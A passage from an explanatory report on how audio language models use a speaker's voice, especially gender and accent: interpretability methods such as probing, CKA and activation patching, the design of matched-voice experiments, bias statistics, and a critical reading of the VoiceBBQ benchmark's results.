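where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. The result is 1 when the sentences have the same arrangement relative to one another in both styles, apart from rotation and overall size, and 0 when the two arrangements are unrelated.

Suppose an encoder represents three sentences in a normal voice as (1, 0), (4, 0) and (7, 0), and the same sentences whispered as (1, 1), (4, 1) and (7, 1). A probe that checks whether the second number is above 0.5 identifies every whisper. But CKA first subtracts each set's column averages, which removes this difference and turns both sets into (−3, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 0), so their CKA is exactly 1.

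Whisper-large-v2 comes close to this example. CKA between pairs of styles stayed between 0.92 and 1.00 in all 32 encoder layers and was about 0.99 at the last, while probe accuracy rose from about 51 to 83 percent. In Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, CKA fell from about 0.95 to 0.60 at the adapter, while probe accuracy hardly changed. A linear map can lower CKA without changing probe accuracy by stretching the directions in which the styles differ.

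CKA could fail to detect gender in the same way. If women's voices shift all of an encoder's vectors by roughly the same amount, men's and women's recordings will be nearly identical as measured by CKA, but the next layer of the network can still separate them with a weighted sum.

### Swapping vectors between two runs

To find out whether information inside a model affects its answer, researchers change that information and check whether the answer changes. Activation patching does this by copying a vector from one run of the model into another. For example, the two runs can use a woman's and a man's recording of the same request.

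1. Run the model on the woman's recording and store its vectors at every layer and position.
2. Run it on the man's recording with the same prompt, and record the score m of the answer under study.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one vector with the stored vector from the same layer and position. The later layers compute their results from the replacement as usual.
4. Subtract the score in step 2 from the new score.

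If the score moves towards its value in the woman's run, the replaced vector contains something about the recording that affects the answer. Testing every vector separately in a model with 32 layers and 100 positions would take 3,200 patched runs.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes when each number in a vector changes slightly:

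effect ≈ (v_stored − v_current) · ∂m/∂v

For example, if the stored vector is (0.6, 0.4), the current one is (0.2, 0.5) and the gradient is (2, −1), the estimated effect is 0.4 × 2 + (−0.1) × (−1) = 0.9. One backward pass supplies the gradients for every layer and position. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly between the two vectors, so it can be wrong when they are far apart.

### A voice against a written claim

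Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues used attribution patching to study speaker gender in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (October 2026). They paired recordings with false written descriptions, for example a woman's voice with the claim that the speaker was an adult male. The models had to give the speaker's gender, and the prompts included a warning that the description might not match the audio. The six models followed the false claim in 70.7 to 98.5 percent of usable cases.

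In Qwen2-Audio, a probe identified the speaker's gender with 100 percent accuracy from encoder layer 13 onward, and the information was still present after the adapter. Without a written claim about the speaker's gender, the model named it correctly 98.7 percent of the time. When the voice and the claim conflicted, the model followed the claim in 94.9 percent of cases.

Attribution patching estimated the text's contribution to the output at 3.29 and the audio's at 0.18, a ratio of about 18 to 1. As a check, the researchers kept only the top 20 percent of components by estimated effect, and these reproduced the full model's behaviour. This suggests that the method found the right components, but it doesn't confirm the ratio, which depends on linear approximations.

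Another experiment shows that the model could have used the voice. Banerjee and colleagues let Qwen2-Audio answer freely but stopped the generated words from drawing on the written claim in layers 10 to 21. The share of answers that named the false gender fell from 100 to 43 percent (95 percent interval, 27 to 61 percent), and the share that named the true one rose from 0 to 57 percent. The test was small, but the change is too large to be chance.

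These conflicts differ from ordinary use, where a caller's request seldom comes with a false written statement about the caller. *DEAF* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between sound and meaning, distinguishes a model that follows a written prompt over the audio from one that relies on the spoken words instead of the sound. The 18-to-1 ratio concerns the first kind of failure in a single model from 2024.

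Rahul and colleagues' near-perfect gender probe score for the last layer of Gemma-4-12B needs some caution, because it came from a single collection of acted speech. When Peng and colleagues trained a gender probe on one collection and tested it on another, its accuracy on that model's last layer was 56.6 percent. The weights that separate men from women in one set of recordings may not work on another set with different microphones and speaking conditions, and a language model has to handle speech from all these conditions.

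### Changing the answer from inside

Peng and Nuchged, whose study appeared in August 2026, tested whether tone can affect the answers of four models: Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. They first measured how much each model gained from the recording. The baseline was its score when it saw only a transcript, and the reference was its score when the transcript also described the tone, for example "with anger":

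share recovered = (recording − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

For questions and statements, three of the models recovered between 30 and 36 percent, and DeSTA2.5-Audio recovered nothing. Results for emotion ranged from 16 to 92 percent. In seven of the eleven model and dataset combinations that the researchers could test fairly, a late layer contained the right category, but the model's answers expressed only part of that information.

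The researchers then took the model's vector at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms the first word of its answer, and replaced it with the vector from a recording of the opposite category with matching words. They did this at the layer where the category was easiest to read. All 36 shifts in the answer scores went in the predicted direction. On CREMA-D, a collection of acted emotional speech, putting the vector from an angry recording into Qwen2.5-Omni's run on a neutral one raised the log-odds of "angry" by 3.37, which multiplies the odds by about 29. The same swap in the first layer had almost no effect.

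A second intervention added a multiple of the average difference between two categories:

h ← h + αd, where d = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average vectors for two groups of recordings, for example angry and neutral ones. With α = 2, the share of angry recordings that Qwen2.5-Omni recognised on CREMA-D rose from 36.6 to 100 percent. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that a large enough α also makes the model label some neutral recordings as angry, so the change biases the answer instead of restoring accurate perception.

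The causal evidence is also weaker than the consistent signs suggest. The researchers chose the layer whose vectors most favoured the right answer word when the model's output weights were applied to them. At a layer this late in the network, the vector at the last position may already contain most of the model's answer. Moving it from one run to another would then change the output whether or not the model normally makes much use of tone.

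Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, looked at earlier stages too. Their March 2026 study covers five models from the DeSTA, Qwen and Voxtral families and four attributes, including gender. Instead of a second voice, the comparison run used silence. They patched vectors from the real recording into the silent run, but only at text positions, and calculated

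recovery rate = (P_patched − P_silent) / (P_real − P_silent)

where P is the probability of the correct answer. If that probability is 0.9 with the recording, 0.4 with silence and 0.8 after patching, the recovery rate is 0.8.

In the two Qwen models, patching had almost no effect in the early layers and a strong effect only in the last third, from about layer 18. In the DeSTA models, the effect grew gradually and levelled off after about layer 15. In Voxtral, it peaked much earlier for gender and emotion. In every model, the effect was largest at the final position of the prompt, the word "is" in "The speaker's gender is". The models therefore seem to take much of the information they use from the audio just before answering.

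In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) applied the output weights to each layer and found a similar pattern for gender. In the same two Qwen models, gender was readable mainly in the middle-to-late layers. The three models in that study named the speaker's gender correctly 67 to 86 percent of the time.

Chen and colleagues kept only the recordings that a model classified correctly but misclassified in their silent version. If a model always answered "male" to silence, only women's recordings would remain in the gender analysis. Every prompt also asked about the attribute. A request for career advice does not mention gender, so it may not prompt the model to retrieve that information from the audio.

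### Why a small contribution can still matter

A speaker's voice could influence a model's decisions even if the model relies mostly on text. Text outweighed audio 18 to 1 in Qwen2-Audio, and the same model could barely describe a whisper. But when two people make the same request, only the audio's contribution differs. The text contributes the same amount in both cases, so it cannot explain or cancel a difference in the model's decisions.

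Suppose a model decides whether to recommend a promotion by adding the contributions of text and voice, measured in log-odds, and that one of two voices adds 0.18 while the other subtracts 0.18. These numbers come from the ratio above and are only illustrative.

| Contribution of the text | Probability of "yes", first voice | Probability of "yes", second voice |
|---|---|---|
| 3.29 | 97.0% | 95.7% |
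| 1.00 | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| 0 | 54.5% | 45.5% |

The voice changes the more likely answer from yes to no when the words make a balanced case, but has little effect when they make a strong one. If the text's contributions were spread evenly between −3.29 and 3.29, this change would happen in about 5.5 percent of requests. A voice effect that always favoured the same group would then consistently disadvantage other speakers in close decisions, even though its average contribution was small.

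Qwen2-Audio also relies on audio much more for some questions than for others, which an average doesn't show. In *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026) selected the 20 of the model's 1,024 attention heads (the parallel parts of each self-attention step) whose attention to the audio best predicted whether the model would answer correctly. A score based on those heads was higher for questions where replacing the audio with silence changed the answer.

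*VIBE* (2026) also provides direct evidence from open-ended answers to recordings of real speakers. It found that accent had a statistically significant effect on Qwen2-Audio's output in three of five tasks, even though text dominated heavily in that model. For gender, the closest causal evidence comes from speech translation, where a system may have to choose a masculine or feminine word for the speaker. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) reports that hiding the most influential 1 to 20 percent of the audio features reversed the choice in 37 to 47 percent of examples.

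A model's results on tone are a poor predictor of its results on gender. Qwen2-Audio described the tone correctly in 19.7 percent of recordings but named the gender correctly in 98.7 percent of Banerjee and colleagues' recordings, so it can use some voice cues much better than others. Gender cues such as vocal-tract length also persist through a whole recording, while a rise in intonation may last a fraction of a second.

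A model can disregard an angry tone and still recognise the words, but it can't disregard accent as easily. *ACES* found that weakening the accent-related directions in a speech recogniser raised its average word error rate from 32.7 to 33.0 percent. This small increase is consistent with the idea that accent and word recognition share some features, so training a language model to ignore accent may be harder than training it to ignore tone.

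Stronger models also make more use of the voice. In a November 2026 study, Peng and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with 19 open models on 30 tasks about properties of a whole recording, such as the speaker's gender, accent or emotion. Replacing a synthetic voice reading the transcript with the original recording improved accuracy by 27.7 percentage points for Gemini and by 9.8 on average for the open models.

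Further training can close part of that gap. Peng and colleagues added small sets of trainable weights to the middle layers of Gemma-4-12B and trained them on questions about sound. The model's accuracy on one gender recognition test rose from 52.4 percent, close to chance, to 75.5 percent. Developers have good reasons to train models this way, since an assistant that misses sarcasm or distress is less useful. But the same training can also make it easier for the model to use a speaker's gender when it answers other questions.

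## How to test whether the voice changes a decision

Researchers test whether a voice changes a model's decisions by playing the model the same words in two voices and comparing its answers. Psychologists tested people this way decades before anyone tested language models.

### One speaker in two guises

In 1960 Wallace Lambert and three colleagues published an experiment on how English and French Canadians in Montreal judged each other. They recorded four bilingual men reading the same philosophical passage, once in English and once in French. Students then rated the speaker's personality in each recording, not knowing that they heard each man twice. According to Cargile's *Language Attitudes*, the men's average ratings were higher in English on several traits, including intelligence and kindness. The speakers and the message were the same, so Lambert's team attributed the difference to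 the listeners' attitudes. This design became the matched-guise technique. A guise is one speaker's performance in one language or accent.

The researchers scored each listener's reaction as a signed difference. Preston (1963) explains in *Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices* that a score of +3 for intelligence meant the listener rated a man three points higher when he spoke English than when he spoke French. French Canadian listeners also preferred the English guises.

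*Methods for exploring the social consequences of listening* points out that using one speaker for both guises keeps the speech rate, melody and voice quality roughly constant. The match is only rough because people may change how they sound when they switch languages. Preston worried that a man might be rated less intelligent in French because he actually "sounds" less intelligent when he speaks it.

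A researcher can easily hide the repetition from a language model by starting a new conversation for each recording. Hiding it may not matter much with human listeners. Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises* describes a man in Oman who recognised his aunt in both guises and still rated her as much less educated in Baluchi than in Arabic.

Few people can speak convincingly as both a man and a woman, or in six accents. Researchers who can't find such speakers record different people instead, which is called the verbal guise technique. Cargile describes this as giving up some control in return for more natural speech. Researchers testing gender in audio language models nearly always face the same choice. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* by keeping the recording fixed and changing only the image of a face shown to the model.

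### The voice effect as a formula

Let w be the words of a request, a and b two voices, and Y the model's output written as a number, for example 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The voice effect is

VE(a, b) = E_w [ E(Y | w, a) − E(Y | w, b) ]

The two inner expectations average over the model's randomness, because the model may answer the same recording differently each time. The outer expectation averages over requests. If a model recommends a raise in 52 percent of cases for voice a and 50 percent for voice b, the voice effect is 2 percentage points.

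A claim about gender or accent concerns groups of voices, so the researcher also has to average over many voices in each group:

VE(A, B) = average of E(Y) over voices in A − average of E(Y) over voices in B

An average over requests can also hide effects in opposite directions. Suppose a model recommends engineering jobs more often to men and nursing jobs more often to women. If Y is 1 whenever the model recommends the job, the two effects could cancel out. The researcher should therefore choose the kinds of request in advance and calculate the effect separately for each.

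### Four ways to make matched recordings

**Stock synthetic voices** are the cheapest option. A synthesis service supplies them ready-made, and they can read any text. *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) used one male and one female voice per language from Microsoft's Azure service. The researchers chose voices whose perceived gender stays the same whatever the text. But two stock voices also differ in speed, apparent age and tone.

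**Voice cloning** uses a short sample of a real speaker to produce any sentence in that speaker's voice. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, cloned the voices of one man and one woman for each of six English accents. They generated 40 questions in each voice, with and without hesitations, which gave 960 recordings.

However, a clone may not keep the whole accent. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. The 67 listeners found the clones easier to understand than the originals, and the gain was larger for the accented speakers. They also thought the accented clones sounded less like their original speakers than the standard clones did. The likely explanation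 is that cloning weakens accents. If English clones behave the same way, experiments based on them will tend to underestimate the effect of accent.

The usual automatic check, which measures the distance between a speaker-recognition network's vectors for the clone and the original, would probably miss this. With five such networks, the study found no reliable difference in this distance between accented and standard speakers after allowing for how much each speaker's own recordings varied.

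**Different people reading one script** provide real accents without synthesis artefacts. *VIBE* used recordings of 406 non-native English speakers reading the same paragraph and 91 actors performing the same 12 sentences. The speakers still differ in speed, fluency, microphone and room. Using many speakers averages out these differences only if they are unrelated to the groups being compared. Existing recordings also limit which decisions a researcher can test. The scripts don't include a request for a raise, for example, so *VIBE* supplied the task in a written prompt.

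**Pitch shifting** edits a single recording, which keeps the words, timing and accent the same. Raising a man's average pitch from 115 to 200 hertz multiplies it by about 1.74. If the software speeds up the waveform, the formants rise by the same factor, although women's formants are typically only 15 to 20 percent higher than men's. If it leaves the formants unchanged, the result combines a high pitch with the formants of a man's longer vocal tract. Neither version is a realistic woman's voice, so pitch shifting is better for testing whether a model responds to pitch than whether it responds to gender.

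Researchers can edit other features in the same way. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) changed the speed of cloned speech by 25 percent in each direction and its loudness by 50 percent. Speed had a noticeably larger effect on the measured bias than loudness. Two groups that speak at different speeds could therefore get different answers because of speed alone, so it is worth checking that matched recordings have similar lengths.

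### An example with 1,000 requests

Suppose a researcher plays a model 1,000 requests for advice, each in voice A and voice B, and the model answers yes or no.

| | Voice B: yes | Voice B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Voice A: yes** | 485 | 35 |
| **Voice A: no** | 15 | 465 |

The model says yes 520 times to voice A and 500 times to voice B, so the voice effect is 2 percentage points. Of the 50 answers that change, 35 favour A and 15 favour B. McNemar's test asks whether chance could plausibly produce so uneven a split. If n₁₂ and n₂₁ are the numbers of changes in each direction,

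χ² = (n₁₂ − n₂₁)² / (n₁₂ + n₂₁) = (35 − 15)² / (35 + 15) = 8.0

If a changed answer were equally likely to favour either voice, a value this large would occur about 0.5 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.005). The 95 percent interval for the voice effect runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 points.

The statistic does not use the 950 unchanged answers. Comparing 520 out of 1,000 with 500 out of 1,000 without pairing would give a p-value of about 0.37, because the large differences between easy and difficult requests would count as noise. Pairing removes those differences because both voices make the same requests.

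When few answers change, the choice of formula can determine whether the result is significant. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example with one change in one direction and seven in the other. The formula above gives p = 0.034, while an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives 0.070. They recommend the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.039. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5 percent in the 9,595 scenarios they examined. For the 1,000 requests, the exact p-value is 0.0066 and the mid-p value is 0.0046, so all three versions give a significant result at the 5 percent level.

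If the 50 changes instead split 25 each way, the statistic and the estimated voice effect are both 0, although the data would still be compatible with an effect of up to about 1.4 points in either direction. The model's answers are unstable, but they don't favour either voice overall.

To find out how much of this instability comes from changing the voice, the researcher can play voice A twice. If 30 answers change between the two runs, most of the original 50 changes were probably noise. Noise should split about evenly, so removing 15 changes in each direction from the original example leaves 20 in favour of A and none in favour of B. The effect still favours A, but a better estimate is that the voice changed about 2 percent of the answers, not 5 percent.

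The second run should use a new recording in the same voice. Many researchers set the model to choose the most probable token at every step, so it gives the same answer to the same file almost every time. Repeating the file would then suggest there is no noise, even if a second reading by the same speaker would change many answers.

McNemar's test works only when there are two possible answers. *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025) uses an extension called Bowker's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction for every pair of answers.

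### Log odds ratio and total variation distance

Some researchers make the model choose between two terms, such as two professions, and report how strongly the choice depends on the voice as a log odds ratio. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) is one example. Suppose a model picks "engineer" over "nurse" for 60 of 100 men's recordings and 45 of 100 women's. The odds are 60/40 = 1.5 for men and 45/55 = 0.82 for women, so

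log odds ratio = ln(1.5 / 0.82) ≈ 0.61

Zero means no difference, and swapping the groups only changes the sign. If the recordings are independent, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.04 to 1.17, so 200 recordings are barely enough to distinguish even a 15-point gap from zero.

On this measure, a rise from 1 to 2 percent is about equal to a rise from 50 to 67 percent, because both roughly double the odds. This makes the measure useful for comparing rare and common answers, but it can make a tiny change in the number of decisions look large.

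Paired data allow two log odds ratios. In the example with 1,000 requests, the totals give ln[(520/480) / (500/500)] = 0.08, while the changed answers alone give ln(35/15) = 0.85. The smaller number describes the change in the model's overall rate of saying yes, and the larger one estimates the change in the odds for a given request. Most of those requests were so clear-cut that even a sizeable change in the odds left the answer the same. A log odds ratio is hard to interpret unless the researchers specify which one they used.

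For answers with many possible values, such as suggested hobbies, researchers can use total variation distance (TVD). It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵥ |P(v) − Q(v)|

| | Cooking | Hiking | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's voices | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Women's voices | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Absolute difference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Here TVD is ½ × 0.4 = 0.2, so the researcher would have to change 20 percent of one group's suggestions to match the other's. TVD is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common.

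*VIBE* adapts the formula to more than two groups. It averages each group's distance from the mean distribution P̄, then rescales the result so that the maximum is 100 for any number of groups |G|:

nTVD = 100 × [average of TVD(P_g, P̄) over groups g] / (1 − 1/|G|)

In the hobby example, the mean distribution is 30, 40 and 30 percent, and each group's TVD from it is 0.1, so nTVD = 100 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 20. For two groups, the score is always 100 times the ordinary TVD between them. The highest gender score in *VIBE* is 46, which by this formula means the two distributions overlap by 54 percent, although *VIBE* describes them as barely overlapping.

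TVD cannot be negative, so random variation pushes it above zero. Even if a model chose between two answers by tossing a fair coin, 100 recordings per group would produce an average TVD of about 0.06. Rare answers inflate the score further, so *VIBE* discards any value that appears fewer than 10 times. A score needs to be compared with the scores that chance alone would produce.

A low TVD can also be misleading. A model that rates every job candidate "solid mid-level" will score near zero, even if it would favor some speakers when forced to rank them. *VIBE* acknowledges that a low score alone does not establish fairness.

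### Rival explanations and their controls

Even a clear difference between recordings may have a cause other than the speaker's gender or accent.

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model's answers vary from run to run | Use a second recording in the same voice |
| The model misheard one of the voices | Compare word error rates, then run the transcripts alone |
| One voice has more synthesis artefacts or a worse recording | Compare quality scores and repeat the test with human recordings |
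| One unusual speaker stands for a whole group | Use many voices per group and cluster the statistics by voice |
| A few of many comparisons look significant by chance | Correct for the number of tests |

To check for misheard words, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues had their three models transcribe the recordings before comparing the quality of the models' answers. The word error rate was between 5.8 and 9.1 percent for every accent with OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, but with LFM2-Audio it ranged from 15.1 percent for Southern British English to 116.2 percent for Indian English. Added words can push the rate above 100 percent, and LFM2-Audio sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it, so the check reveals little about what that model heard.

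Equal error rates do not rule out mishearing as the cause either, because a missing "not" counts the same as a missing "the". A stricter control is to transcribe each recording and give the language model only the text. If the answers differ between the two voices' transcripts, recognition errors could explain at least part of the original difference. If they don't, the researcher can look for another cause. The researcher can also repeat the analysis using only the requests that the model transcribed perfectly in both voices. Neither control is conclusive, since a model may process speech differently when it answers a question than when it transcribes one.

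**Artefacts and recording quality.** Programs such as UTMOS predict how natural people would find a recording. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues found no significant difference in these scores between accents or genders. This rules out a large difference in overall quality, but recordings with the same score can have different faults, such as a metallic sound or odd pauses. Repeating the experiment with a second synthesis system helps, because the two systems are unlikely to produce the same artefacts. Human recordings are even better. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* found the same main patterns after replacing its stock voices with clones of three real speakers, but the clones were still synthetic.

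**One speaker standing for a group.** Preston had noticed this problem by 1963. He repeated the Montreal experiment with eight bilingual speakers, paired by sex and kind of French. With one exception, he found almost twice as many significant differences between the two speakers in a pair as between the two languages. The language difference went in opposite directions for the two speakers about as often as it went in the same direction. If he had used only one speaker from each pair, his conclusions would often have depended on which one he picked.

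More recordings of the same speakers do not solve the problem. Suppose that voices within a group differ from one another with a standard deviation s_v, and single answers vary with a standard deviation s_y. With V voices and N recordings in total, the standard error of the group's average is approximately

SE = √(s_v² / V + s_y² / N)

If s_v is 3 percentage points and s_y is 50, a typical value for yes-or-no answers, two voices with 10,000 recordings in total give a standard error of 2.2 points. Twenty voices with 1,000 recordings in total give 1.7 points. Adding recordings reduces only the second term.

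The statistical test also has to count each speaker, rather than each recording, as one independent observation. *VIBE* uses a permutation test that randomly reassigns whole speakers to the groups 10,000 times and recalculates the score each time. The p-value is the share of these random scores that are at least as high as the real one. Shuffling single recordings would treat dozens of answers to one actor's recordings as independent evidence and make the result look far more certain than it is.

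The number of voices limits how low the p-value from this test can be. With four voices per gender, there are 70 ways to divide the eight voices into two groups of four. Swapping the two groups gives the same TVD, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With three voices per gender, the lowest possible p-value is 0.10, and with one, the p-value is always 1. An experiment with one man and one woman can show that a model treats those two voices differently, but it provides no statistical basis for a claim about men and women in general.

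This problem is common in tests of accents. *RVCBench* (2026), a test of voice-cloning systems across 12 English accents, gives no margin of error for accents represented by one speaker, such as Welsh. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues acknowledge that with only two speakers per accent, they cannot fully separate accent from the individual speaker and from synthesis artefacts.

**Many comparisons.** Twelve models, five tasks and two attributes make 120 tests, as in *VIBE*. If no model responded to the voice at all, about six of these tests would still have p-values below 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the results that a researcher reports as significant. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one, in position k, that satisfies

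p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / m

That result and all those before it count as significant. For example, the p-values 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30 have the limits 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first three pass, but 0.045 does not, although it would have counted as significant if it had been the only test. The correction works only if the researcher includes every test, even those with uninteresting results.

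### Why text is not a neutral voice

Some studies also compare a model's answers to spoken requests with its answers to the same requests in writing. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* correctly treats this as a separate question from whether the model responds differently to men's and women's voices.

Suppose a model approves 60 percent of requests when they are typed, 52 percent when they are spoken in voice A, and 50 percent when they are spoken in voice B. Switching from text to speech lowers the approval rate by 8 or 10 points, but switching between the voices changes it by only 2 points. If the rates for A and B were instead 70 and 50 percent, the average for speech would equal the rate for text, even though the voice effect would be 20 points.

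A model may respond differently to speech than to text even if it treats every voice identically. It may misrecognize words, have had less training on spoken requests, or have learned to answer them more briefly. Text also can't serve as a neutral midpoint between two voices, because a typed request has no pitch or accent.

A text condition is still useful because it shows how a cascade with the same language model would answer if its transcripts were correct. To help test whether speech increases gender bias, a researcher can also compare the gap in answers between men's and women's voices with the gap between texts that mention a man and texts that mention a woman. But a written statement of gender is more explicit than a voice, so a larger gap in one condition may only mean that its cue was stronger.

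## Answers to multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests make it easy to compare a model's answers to two voices, because a program can count how often the chosen option changes. VoiceBBQ, the main test of this kind for gender and accent, is a spoken version of a text benchmark.

### How BBQ scores bias

*BBQ* (2021), the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, consists of short stories about people, each with a question and three possible answers, one of them a form of "unknown". In one item about age, someone overhears a teenager and an older adult talking about how they relax, and both mention beer. The question is "Who is a binge drinker?" Nothing in the story settles this, so the item is ambiguous and the right answer is "unknown". A disambiguated version adds the missing fact, for example that the older adult drank twelve beers last Saturday and the teenager drank one. If a model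 still answers "the teenager", it has probably relied on a stereotype instead of the evidence.

Other items ask the opposite question, such as who drinks in moderation, so that a model doesn't look biased just because it always names the same person.

The bias score for disambiguated items counts how many of the answers other than "unknown" fit the stereotype. *Listen and Speak Fairly* (2024), an early study of bias in audio language models, gives it as

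s_dis = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

If a model answers "unknown" to 200 of 1,000 items and 480 of its other 800 answers fit the stereotype, the score is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, or 20 percent. A score of 100 percent means that every such answer fits the stereotype, and −100 percent means that none does. For ambiguous items, the formula multiplies the score by the share of items the model got wrong:

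s_amb = (1 − accuracy) × s_dis

A model that correctly answers "unknown" most of the time therefore gets a score near zero, even if its few other answers are all stereotyped.

*Listen and Speak Fairly* applied BBQ's gender items to three families of audio language models and to cascades, using six synthetic voices. The audio models often failed to answer "unknown" when the story didn't give enough information to answer the question. On ambiguous items about men and women, Qwen-Audio answered 1.75 percent correctly, while a cascade using the same underlying language model answered 56.7 percent correctly. The study suggests that the cause may be the audio models' training data, in which most examples had a specific answer. It tested bias in response to the words of the story and left the effect of the speaker's voice for later work.

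### VoiceBBQ's results

Choi and colleagues studied that question in September 2025 using two models from 2024, LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio. They used 16 synthetic voices to record the stories of all 58,492 BBQ items, producing 935,872 recordings, and gave the models the questions and answer options as text. The voices were divided equally between male and female and between American and British accents.

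The table gives the change in the bias score for disambiguated items, in percentage points. A positive number means a higher score for men's voices than for women's, or for American accents than for British ones. The standard errors are rough estimates based on the spread among the eight voices of each gender.

| Category | LLaMA-Omni, gender | Standard error | Qwen2-Audio, gender | LLaMA-Omni, accent | Qwen2-Audio, accent |
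|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Disability | 0.3 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gender identity | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| Nationality | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.4 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| Physical appearance | −0.5 | 2.7 | −0.7 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Race and ethnicity | 2.1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Race and socioeconomic status | 7.3 | 6.7 | −0.5 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Race and gender | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
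| Religion | 4.9 | 3.0 | −0.7 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Socioeconomic status | 5.3 | 1.9 | 0.0 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.9 | 2.3 | 3.3 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Qwen2-Audio's score differed by less than one point between men's and women's voices in ten of the eleven categories, while LLaMA-Omni's differed by four points or more in four categories. On items about socioeconomic status, LLaMA-Omni scored −14.5 percent for women's voices and −9.2 percent for men's. By the formula above, the share of stereotyped answers was 42.8 percent for women's voices and 45.4 percent for men's, a difference of about 27 answers in every 1,000.

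With voices as the unit of analysis, LLaMA-Omni shows the clearest gender effect on gender identity items, where the difference is nearly five standard errors. The effect on race and ethnicity items also remains significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for eleven comparisons, while the effect on socioeconomic items falls just short. The evidence for an accent effect is weaker. Choi and colleagues report a highly significant one on socioeconomic items, but the scores for the two accents differ by only 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 2.4.

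The largest difference in the table, 7.3 points, is probably not a real effect. On disambiguated items that combine race and socioeconomic status, the paper reports LLaMA-Omni's accuracy as 63.2 percent with women's voices and 37.6 percent with men's, but 62.2 percent with all voices together. The first two figures average 50.4 percent, so at least one of the three must be wrong.

The accuracies for ambiguous items in this category are consistent with one another, and they imply that twelve of the voices average at least 99 percent while the four British women's voices average about 68 percent. No similar gap appears in the other ten categories. A fault in one batch of recordings or outputs would explain the gap better than a response to British women.

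### The McNemar column

Choi and colleagues tested whether answers differed between voices using McNemar's test, which compares the number of changed answers in each direction. The values in their results table can't be chi-square statistics, although the table labels them that way. A chi-square value with one degree of freedom is significant at the 5 percent level above 3.84, so 40 of the 44 values should be significant, but only five have stars marking them as such. For LLaMA-Omni and speaker gender, the table marks a value of 88 as significant and a value of 233 as not significant.

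These numbers make more sense as counts. For an exact McNemar test, statsmodels, a common Python library, returns the smaller of the two counts of changed answers as the "statistic". A value of 88 would then be significant if about 118 or more answers changed in the other direction, and 233 would not be significant if fewer than about 279 did. This reading is an inference, because neither the preprint nor the version that Choi and colleagues published in November 2025 lists the changed answers.

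If the inference is right, the stars may still be correct, but the table caption's claim that higher values indicate greater variability due to the voice is misleading. A high value would show that many answers changed in both directions, which can happen in a large category even if the model favours neither voice. The inference does not explain why the value of 1 for race and socioeconomic status has no star. A 26-point gap in accuracy between men's and women's voices would require far more answers to change in one direction than the other, which would make the test highly significant.

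### What the scores measure

All the bias scores in VoiceBBQ are negative, for both audio models and for the two text models they build on. Taken literally, the scores mean that all four usually answered against the stereotype, but they may partly reflect the mix of correct answers in the test. The original Qwen text model answered 99.3 percent of the disambiguated items about race and socioeconomic status correctly, and its bias score on them was −36.3 percent. A nearly perfect model can only get such a score if about 32 percent of the correct answers count as stereotyped. In a balanced test, half of them would, and the score would be near zero. In *Listen and Speak Fairly*, for example, a GPT-4o cascade with 97.2 percent accuracy scored 0.8 percent.

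Zero is therefore not a neutral point in at least part of VoiceBBQ. Because both voices read the same items, a difference between their scores is still evidence that answers changed, but it is less clear whether the answers moved towards or away from stereotypes. For example, LLaMA-Omni's score for socioeconomic status is higher with men's voices, which suggests more stereotyping, but also closer to zero, which would normally suggest less bias.

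The scores for ambiguous items provide no independent check, because in every category each model's ambiguous score is its disambiguated score multiplied by its error rate on ambiguous items. For LLaMA-Omni on age, that is −0.187 × 0.345 = −0.065. The calculation does not use the direction of the wrong answers to ambiguous questions, which those items are meant to measure.

The way the answers were read may also have created some changes. The models replied freely, and software matched each reply to one of the three options. According to one appendix, a language model did the matching, but according to another, a program picked the option with the most similar spelling. With the second method, a small change in wording could change the recorded choice even if the meaning stayed the same.

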